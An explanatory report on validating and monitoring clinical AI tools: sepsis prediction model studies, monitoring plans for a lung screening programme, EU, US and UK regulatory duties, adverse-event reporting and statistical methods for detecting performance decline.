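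### Studies of the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adapted the model to their own patients. They compared the systems at whatever score caught 60% of sepsis cases:

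| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version was better at every site than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 when run in the background on the same patients. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more cases. The last column also matters, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. If the excluded patients count as misses, the share of cases caught at Michigan drops from 60% to about 42%.

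The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, 0.94 under the one American hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. Easy cases also raised the overall figure, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish, the AUC under the training definition was only 0.75.

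Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the sepsis model without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. When they judged each hospitalization by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged scores hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method doesn't count false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm.

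At the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% among patients under 34. The 35% figure is imprecise because only 54 of these younger patients had sepsis. The AUC in this group was 0.87, which suggests that the model ranks younger patients' risk well but that the threshold used for all ages is too high for them.

Medical AI often loses some of its accuracy at new sites. *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*, a review of AI for dental images, found that systems often performed worse on outside data. In the sepsis studies, changing the definition or the counting method could alter the results as much as changing the hospital.

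### Why the criteria come first

The sepsis model's AUC can be correctly reported as 0.94 or 0.62, depending on the measure used. A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can justify either approving or rejecting the model, and this risk is greater if the hospital has already paid for the product. The FDA asks manufacturers to specify success and failure criteria in advance, give clinical reasons for them, and keep the test data hidden from the model's developers. If a hospital changes the threshold in response to a test, it should check the new threshold on other cases.

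The criteria should state the definition of the disease, the threshold, the minimum sensitivity overall and for each subgroup, and the largest number of alerts that staff can handle. Subgroups need their own minimums because a system can perform well on average but dangerously badly for some patients. The FDA recommends analysing results by factors including sex, age, ethnicity, site and equipment. But it asks only for a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup, so a hospital may want stricter rules.

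For the small clinic in the screening programme, the rule might require the tool to detect at least 16 of last year's 20 cancers. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% at the clinic would pass about 96% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 60% only about 5%. The rule can't reliably exclude mediocre tools, since one with a sensitivity of 80% would pass 63% of the time.

Chance failures become more likely as the number of subgroups grows. With ten subgroups of this size and the same rule for each, a tool with 90% sensitivity in every subgroup would fail the test in at least one about 36% of the time. Because a failure could also reflect a real weakness, a safer plan, agreed beforehand, is for radiologists to read that subgroup's scans without the tool until a larger test shows whether it is sensitive enough there.

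### What a silent trial leaves out

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the tool's output, because nobody sees it. Suppose radiologists working alone catch 90% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated to the tool's. They should then find 45 of the 50 cancers that the tool misses each year. If they come to rely on the tool and find only 30, the programme misses 20 cancers a year instead of five, even if they act on every correct flag. Requiring them to read each scan before seeing the output reduces this risk, but they may still read faster if they expect the tool to catch their mistakes.

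Reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without a tool, can detect some over-reliance before patients are at risk. The FDA says they are typically the main evaluation for tools that help clinicians interpret medical images. But clinicians may be more careful in a study than at the end of a long shift, so a limited release is still necessary.

Staff may also stop responding to a tool that is usually wrong. At the thresholds in the four-system study, they would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Many hospitals temporarily mute repeat alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later useful ones. A hospital can test a muting rule during a silent trial, but not whether tired nurses will ignore alerts. *Quantification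 of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, after nurses said there were too many.

When clinicians see a model's outputs, their responses can also change the data used in later tests. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could be counted as correct because of its own effect. They think this effect was limited at their four sites, since sepsis rates stayed about the same and the original model had already been producing alerts. The distortion could be larger at a hospital introducing its first sepsis alert.

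Accuracy in a silent trial is not evidence that patients will do better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They consider it open to serious bias, because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. A hospital could get better evidence by choosing at random which wards start using the model first and comparing them with the others over the same months.

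### How many authorised devices have had such tests

Li and colleagues suggest that the share of FDA summaries describing a prospective test has stayed near 10% because the agency mainly requires such tests for certain types of device. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that about half of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study at the time of approval. A quarter of the devices were explicitly documented as having had no such study.

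Far fewer studies test whether patients benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. Of those trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some.

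Devices without clinical testing also account for most recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A silent trial or limited release might find faults that appear this early, though these figures don't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

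### Whether every hospital should run its own tests

Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system adopting the sepsis model validate it locally, and *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also argues for local evaluation. The range of thresholds, from 14 to 37, is strong evidence for this, because Michigan would not have learned from a test elsewhere that it should use 14.

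The main objection to local testing is its cost. A test needs people who can extract records, establish the correct diagnoses and analyse the results, and small hospitals often don't have them. If all 731 hospitals that use the revised model ran their own tests, they would repeat much of the work. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for local tests because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, American insurers cover authorised devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit.

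Many hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The Mass General Brigham study included two small rural hospitals, which together had 31 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the public health definition. If the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 17 percentage points either way.

Shared testing could solve part of this problem. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study ran the same analysis on their own records and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. Some researchers favour shared laboratories that would test products on data from many hospitals and publish the results. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that health systems keep lists of approved AI tools, much as they do for drugs, and vet each tool against local standards.

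A shared test can measure accuracy and compare subgroups using far more cases than a small hospital will ever have, and one such test of the original sepsis model could have given hundreds of hospitals early warning. A shared test can't show whether a particular hospital's blood results reach the model on time or how many alerts its nurses will receive. Even a small hospital can check both in a silent trial lasting a few weeks, because this requires few or no confirmed diagnoses. It can then start with a threshold from similar hospitals and adjust it as its own cases accumulate.

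## Assigning responsibility for monitoring

A tool that has passed its local tests still needs someone to monitor it. Otherwise a fault can last for months, because the radiologists assume that the maker is checking the tool and the maker assumes that the hospital would complain. Whoever is responsible for monitoring needs logs, a source of labels, a baseline to compare results with, thresholds that trigger an investigation, and regular review dates. Staff need a way to report problems, and a named person must have the authority to switch the tool off.

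### A monitoring plan for the lung screening programme

For the running example, the plan fits on one page:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The programme's lead radiologist, with a named deputy; a medical physicist prepares the figures |
| Baseline | From the silent trial: 5.9% of scans flagged, or about 56 a week, with separate figures for each site. From the test on past scans: sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%. Also the tool's scores on 100 stored scans |
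| Logs | For every scan: site, machine, software versions, threshold, score, and the radiologist's reading before and after seeing the output. Kept for five years |
| Labels | Biopsies and follow-up scans; cancers that radiologists find on scans the tool cleared; a yearly match with the cancer registry |
| Thresholds for investigation | Fewer than 34 or more than 78 flags in a week; any change in the scores of the stored scans; 20 or more cancers in a quarter that radiologists found and the tool cleared, or five in a year at the small clinic |
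| Review | Figures every week, a meeting every month, registry results every year, and an extra review after any change of scanner, software or procedure |
| User reports | A button in the reading software; the owner replies within two working days and informs the maker |
| Stopping | The duty radiologist can switch the tool off at one site, and the lead radiologist at all five. Only the medical director can restart it, after a written check |
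| Fallback | Radiologists read without the tool |

As in a silent trial, the count of flags quickly reveals a broken data feed or a threshold that no longer suits the scanners. Chance alone would take the count outside its limits less than once in five years. But the count barely changes when the tool loses sensitivity, because most flags are false alarms. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would reduce the count by only about three flags a week.

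The comparison with radiologists makes up for that weakness. Radiologists who read independently should find about 45 of the 50 cancers that the tool misses in a year, or about 11 a quarter. If the tool's sensitivity stayed the same, the quarterly count would reach the limit of 20 by chance about once in twenty years. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the count would have nearly a three in four chance of reaching that limit each quarter. At the clinic, a fall to 60% would trigger the yearly limit about 90% of the time, compared with 3% if nothing had changed.

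This check depends on the radiologists reading carefully before they see the output. If they start to rely on the tool, they will find fewer of the cancers it misses, and the tool will appear to have improved. The registry match guards against this by counting the cancers that both the radiologists and the tool missed, which should be about five a year. The match takes much longer, so the programme has to keep its logs until the registry results arrive.

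The plan gives different people the power to stop the tool and to restart it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding one output, suspending a tool across a unit and deciding that it is safe to use again, and suggests drills to test whether the arrangement works. A needless suspension causes the lung programme little disruption, since its radiologists already read every scan themselves. A hospital where people no longer read certain scans would need spare staff before it could safely switch its tool off.

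### What practitioners find difficult

Few organisations find it easy to fill in such a page. For the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues gathered practitioners' views at three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal experts, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from 87 papers by theme. This method can identify problems but can't measure how common they are, and the report concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

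Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which apply to the screening tool as follows:

| Category | What it covers | Example in lung screening |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Cancers missed at each site |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Scans that reach the tool late or never |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Radiologists who abandon a correct reading after seeing the output |
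| Security | Attacks and misuse | Someone changing the threshold without permission |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Use on patients with earlier lung surgery, whom the conditions of use exclude |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Needless follow-up scans across the whole country |

The one-page plan mostly covers functionality. Its logs would also let the owner study human factors, because they record each reading before and after the radiologist sees the output. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than they did in the papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that research has neglected them.

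Some participants complained about missing baselines. They asked whether anyone had established how well a system performed initially and how far it could deviate before someone had to act. Others said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. Both problems are easier to fix before release, when the hospital still has its test results at hand and nobody yet depends on the tool.

Missing labels are harder to fix. Participants lacked reliable sets of correct answers, and one of the papers says that labels are often late, expensive or unavailable after release. Logs can be a problem even when every part of a system keeps them, because they sit on separate machines that record different things. If the scanner, the tool and the reporting software in the screening programme each used a different patient number, the physicist could not connect a score with a diagnosis.

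The remaining obstacles are cost and incentives. Monitoring takes computing power and skilled staff, and workshop participants thought some organisations avoid it for that reason. Suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring features that customers won't pay for, and organisations that publish their incidents may face lawsuits. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but one participant warned that people ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Participants also did not settle who should do the monitoring and who should act on the results.

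### Duties under EU law

The AI Act splits monitoring between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Makers of medical devices may build these elements into the monitoring system that device law already requires. The Act originally required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan. The Commission later proposed replacing the template with guidance, and is preparing guidelines.

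Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, a minimum that is far too short for the lung programme's registry match.

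Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries. A single missed cancer probably would not count as an incident under device law, because a tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten when it works as described. Device law also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. This requirement suits gradual failures better, but it works only if the manufacturer counts those incidents.

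In practice, the duties of providers and deployers begin in December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act and in August 2028 for medical devices, the same dates as those of Article 10. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date from which the Act applies, and Articles 72 and 73 have no later date. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the European Union's 2026 amendment delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

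If a maker puts the screening tool on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope but requires the Commission to write equivalent rules that reflect Articles 72 and 73. Under the amendment, new aviation rules need only take account of the Act's technical requirements, which don't include those two articles, though aviation has its own system for reporting incidents.

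The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would ease the rules on medical devices and move them to the group of products that the AI Act mostly doesn't govern directly. A hospital that buys a tool now should write the duties it needs into the contract, including access to logs and notice of faults found elsewhere, because the law may not impose them for years.

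### Duties in the United States

American law already requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals have to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they have no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. For gradual decline, the FDA mainly has recommendations. Its draft lifecycle guidance says that manufacturers should have a plan to detect and respond to changes in performance, and suggests that the plan cover:

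- changes in patients' characteristics or in how common the disease is
- shifts and faults in the input data, such as missing values or duplicate records
- changes in who uses the device and how
- the release of updates and corrections
- the reporting of results to users

Whether a manufacturer has to submit a monitoring plan depends on its device's route to market. The FDA can make monitoring a condition of approval for the riskiest devices and can require it for a new type of device. It generally doesn't require a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most of the roughly 1,450 authorised AI devices have taken this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

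The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a final version would be nonbinding. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after release. Some participants in the debate want such powers, while others think the existing ones are flexible enough.

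Generative AI will make monitoring harder. A tool that writes a report on a scan has no single correct output, and it may give different answers to the same input, so its owner can't simply count errors by comparing its output with a label. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. It imposes no duties. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised.

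In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, said the FDA had also given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI wants American hospitals to take part, but Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals, according to Health Data Management. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them. The two projects could complement each other, since staff can report faults they notice, but a slow decline shows up only in measurements over time.

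### Vehicle crashes and the UK's device rules

Since 2021, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. The order also covers the more serious crashes of cars with driver assistance if the system was active within 30 seconds of the impact.

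A crash is much easier to notice than a missed tumour, so these reports should capture a larger share of failures. They still don't give a crash rate, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove. Companies whose cars transmit detailed data also learn of more crashes and so report more.

The reports also depend on the company's honesty. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars about three weeks after the crash. It could do so because it had the legal power to stop the service, which regulators that can demand reports don't automatically have.

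In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring medical devices took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers must have a monitoring plan, gather information on each device throughout its lifetime, write regular reports and look for rising trends in incidents. The rules cover AI that counts as a medical device but contain no special tests for drift. Staff and patients can report problems through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

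The deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary considerably:

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU and British device rules | Manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health |
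| US device rules | Manufacturer | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US device rules | Hospital | 10 working days for a death or serious injury |
| US order on vehicle crashes | Manufacturer or operator | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for others |

All these deadlines start only when someone learns of the incident. If the screening tool misses a cancer and no one finds it for three years, a deadline of 10 or 15 days makes little difference.

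### What adverse-event reports catch and miss

The FDA's public database of device problems, MAUDE, shows which failures people notice. David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University examined 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021. Patients came to harm in 16% of the events. The most common contributor, in 82% of events, was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using a device accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

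These reports help identify visible faults and dangerous ways of using a device. They are much less useful for finding wrong answers, because a plausible wrong answer gives staff no reason to file a report. When sensitivity at the small clinic falls to 60%, radiologists see six more missed cancers in a year, spread over many weeks and perhaps several readers, and each looks like an occasional miss that everyone expects.

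The database can't supply failure rates either, because nobody records how often each device was used. Ten reports could come from a dangerous product with few users or a safe one with many, and a device with no reports may be one that nobody is checking. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues studied the reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the system is inadequate for judging their safety and effectiveness.

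### Whether the maker, the hospital or a registry should monitor

The case for having the maker monitor a model is that it knows how the model works, can compare all the sites that use it and is usually the only party able to repair it. It also profits from the product, so it seems fair that it should pay for the monitoring. But a maker often can't see what happened to the patients, and privacy law may prevent hospitals from telling it. It also has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favor, and Cruise's reports show how much a company can leave out.

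A hospital has the patients' records and can stop using a tool within minutes. It is also the first to know about a new scanner or a change in how staff work. But monitoring by a hospital, like local testing, is limited by small samples and a lack of specialists. Rao and colleagues record a warning that organisations without enough AI experts may develop blind spots and become overconfident. If every hospital has to monitor every tool alone, the small ones will probably do it badly or stop using the tools.

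A shared registry can detect a drop in sensitivity that individual clinics have too few cases to notice. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at ten clinics with the same unusual machine, and each clinic has 20 cancers a year. Each clinic would see about four misses a year instead of two. It would have no good reason to raise an alarm, because even at 90% sensitivity it would see four or more misses in about 13% of years. The registry would record about 40 misses instead of 20, and at 90% sensitivity a total that high would occur less than once in 10,000 years.

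Registries of artificial joints show that monitoring can work, though not always quickly. In 2007, Australia's national registry reported that the ASR, a type of metal hip, needed replacing unusually often. The registry could not make anyone act on this finding, and the manufacturer did not withdraw the hip from Australia until 2009 or recall it worldwide until 2010.

AI is harder to track than hip implants because the software is updated and each hospital may set its own threshold. A registry has to record the version and the threshold, or it will mix results from what are effectively different products. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports. Comparing them avoids waiting years for outcomes, but it can't reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. A registry also needs money, and hospitals that pay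 to take part would be helping those that don't.

The best division of monitoring duties depends on who can see each kind of failure. Only the hospital can promptly notice that its scans are arriving with the wrong settings, so it needs to run the daily checks and have the power to stop using the system. Pooled results can reveal faults that affect many sites, and a registry independent of the maker is better placed to publish them. The maker should have to respond to those findings by a fixed date. This arrangement costs more than leaving everything to one party, but if the hospital did all the monitoring, most of the evidence about rare failures would go unused.

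### Lighter approval in exchange for more monitoring

Some people would accept less evidence before release if makers monitored their products more closely afterwards. The FDA says that tests before release may not be able to control all the risks. Patients also miss out on a good tool while its maker gathers more data. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials had been considering whether to exempt several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) process.

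Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA ran a pilot programme to explore a related idea, in which software from companies with a good record would get a quicker review and be monitored in use. It concluded that such a system would need new powers from Congress. Without them, a regulator could give up some control before release and have no reliable way to enforce the monitoring meant to replace it.

The risk of this exchange depends on what happens to an error before monitoring finds it. Suppose lighter approval lets through a version of the screening tool whose sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, so it misses 50 more cancers a year. If radiologists read every scan independently, they catch 45 of those, and the plan's quarterly limit has about a 93% chance of raising an alarm within six months. If the tool clears scans without a human reading them, all 50 patients go home undiagnosed each year, and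 a registry match after two years would find about 100 such patients.

Monitoring also needs a baseline, which comes largely from tests before release. The quarterly limit of 20 makes sense only because earlier tests put the tool's sensitivity at 90%. If those tests had been too small to tell 80% from 90%, the programme might have taken 80% as normal and set the limit too high to reveal a problem. Lighter approval is therefore easier to defend when a tool assists a careful reader and its maker has already measured its accuracy well and agreed to a rule for withdrawing it. If a tool works alone and its errors take years to appear, monitoring comes too late to replace missing tests.

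## Detecting a decline in performance

A monitoring plan can detect a decline only if the decline changes something the hospital measures. The hospital can count the model's errors against confirmed diagnoses, compare incoming scans with older ones, or estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. Counting errors is the most reliable method but usually the slowest. The other two methods give results the same day, but they depend on assumptions that may be broken by whatever caused the decline.

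Few of these methods have been evaluated in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluated it in live production and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

### Counting errors with a cumulative-sum chart

In the running example, the screening tool misses 50 cancers a year, or 0.96 a week. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 100 a year, or 1.92 a week. A single week's count can't separate the two, because two or more misses occur in 25% of normal weeks and 57% of bad ones. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from week to week:

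$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Here x_t is the number of misses in week t, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts every week. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't go below zero, years of good results don't offset a later decline.

The best allowance lies between the normal rate λ₀ and the bad rate λ₁ that the hospital most wants to catch. For independent misses at a steady rate, it is

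$$k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)} = \frac{0.96}{\ln 2} \approx 1.39.$$

If there are three, one and two misses in the first three weeks after the decline, S goes from 0 to 1.61, then 1.22, then 1.83. On average it rises by 0.53 a week after the decline, so it takes about nine weeks to reach the threshold, h = 5. In normal weeks S tends to fall back to zero, but a chance run of misses will push it over the threshold about once in five years.

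The small clinic needs its own chart. If sensitivity there falls from 90% to 60%, misses rise from two a year to eight, and the best allowance is about 0.083 a week. The table gives average times for both charts, assuming the hospital learns of each miss immediately.

| Chart | h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, 50 misses a year rising to 100 | 3 | 1 year | 6 weeks |
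| | 5 | 5 years | 9.5 weeks |
| | 7 | 21 years | 13 weeks |
| Small clinic, 2 misses a year rising to 8 | 2 | 7 years | 25 weeks |
| | 4 | 120 years | 1 year |
| | 5 | 500 years | 15 months |

For the whole programme, each extra unit of h roughly doubles the time between false alarms but adds only about two weeks to detection. At the clinic, h = 5 is needlessly strict. With h = 2, three misses within 12 weeks are enough to raise an alarm, and the chart detects the decline in about six months. By then the tool has missed about four of the clinic's cancers instead of one. The clinic has too few cancers for its chart to detect the decline quickly at any setting.

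The monitoring plan sets a quarterly limit of 20 misses, counting only those that radiologists find. The programme-wide decline would raise that count from about 11 a quarter to 22 or 23. The limit produces false alarms about as rarely as h = 7 does. But after the decline, the count has only a 73% chance of reaching 20 in any one quarter, so detection takes about 18 weeks on average, even if the decline begins on the first day of a quarter.

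*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the convention in industrial quality control of first fixing the time between false alarms and then comparing charts by how fast they detect a change. *KAISEN* (2026) shows the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed on risk models for 16 diseases, using 48 runs in which the researchers introduced a shift. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it raised the average delay for detected shifts from 1.5 to 2.9 batches of data and the number of undetected shifts from seven to ten.

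A chart also depends on an accurate baseline. If the tool's sensitivity had been 88% all along, with 60 misses a year, the chart with h = 5 would raise a false alarm about every 18 months instead of every five years. A test on 500 cancers can barely distinguish 88% from 90%. Gomon and Nelissen (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that wrong settings can cause both false alerts and long delays. Their chart, which they tried on the Dutch register of joint replacements, estimates the size of the change from the data, so the hospital doesn't have to guess it.

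### What label delay adds

These detection times don't include label delay, the time between a system's output and when the correct answer becomes known. If a biopsy or follow-up scan reveals each miss after six weeks, the programme's chart takes about 15 weeks instead of nine to detect the decline, and the tool misses about 15 extra cancers in that time. If the misses are found only through a registry match a year later, detection takes about 61 weeks and the number of extra misses rises to almost 60. Label delay also occurs outside medicine. Leest and colleagues give the example of loans, where a default may follow months after the decision to lend.

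Late labels also make recent performance look better than it is. Biopsies take only weeks to confirm most of the cancers that the tool flagged, but a cancer that both the tool and the radiologist missed may take two years to appear. A hospital that calculates last month's sensitivity today will count nearly all the successes and only some of the failures. It can keep this from distorting a comparison with the baseline by giving both periods the same follow-up time, for example by counting only the cancers known six weeks after each scan.

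### Watching many subgroups at once

A hospital that wants to protect small groups may monitor dozens of them, defined by site, machine, age band and sex. If it tests 40 subgroups every week at the usual 5% significance level, it will get on average 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a week, or more than 100 a year, even when nothing is wrong. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Even with a single group, a weekly 5% test has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

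CUSUM charts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Forty charts like the clinic's, each with h = 2, would together produce a false alarm about every ten weeks. Raising h to 4 lengthens that to about three years, but a decline in any subgroup then takes a year to show.

Sequential tests offer a stronger guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate and a lower bound on its error rate since release, and update the lower bound as each label arrives. They raise an alarm when

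$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the increase the user is willing to tolerate. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, fixed in advance. Their lower bound is wide enough to hold at every moment at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen δ, however often someone looks. With 40 subgroups, a hospital can give each test a fortieth of the allowance (0.125% for an overall 5%), and the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is then at most 5%.

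The guarantee comes with slower detection in tools that have been in use for a long time, because the test tracks the average error since monitoring began and a long good period dilutes a later decline. If a tool misses 10% of cancers for two years and 20% after that, and the tolerance is five percentage points, the running average takes another two years to reach the 15% limit. To detect late changes faster, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This brings back occasional false alarms, as with a CUSUM chart.

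Some hospitals may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate). Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no chart with a finite average time to a false alarm can keep this rate below 100% in every case. If no subgroup ever changes, every alarm is false and one will eventually occur, so a hospital that waits for the first alarm will have a false discovery rate of 100%.

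An alternative proposal is to limit the error per unit of expected monitoring time. A hospital that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 52 weeks would set the limit α at 0.1/52, or about 0.0019 a week. If nothing changes, the first false alarm then comes after an average of at least 520 weeks. The method also pools evidence across subgroups. With 40 subgroups, the evidence of a decline in one alone has to reach a threshold of 40/α, but if five decline together, the evidence for each has to reach only 8/α. This suits faults with a common cause, such as a software update that affects several machines.

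*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that another method of controlling the false discovery rate uses a threshold that rises over time, so it can be slow to detect a change that comes late.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Scans arrive long before diagnoses do, so many monitoring tools look for changes in the scans. For a single measurement such as age, a hospital can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. With two samples of 962 scans (one week's work), a gap of about six percentage points is significant at the 5% level, for example if 56% of one week's patients were under 65, compared with 50% in the reference week. With 50,000 scans in each sample, a gap of 0.9 points is enough. The test can therefore miss a large change at a small clinic and raise alarms in a national programme about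 differences too small to matter.

An image has too many pixels to test one by one. A common approach is to let a neural network convert each image into a list of numbers and then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two sets of lists:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \varphi(y_j) \right\|^2.$$

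The x_i are reference images and the y_j are new images. The function φ adds nonlinear combinations of the numbers, so the distance also changes when their spread or shape changes but the averages of the numbers themselves stay the same.

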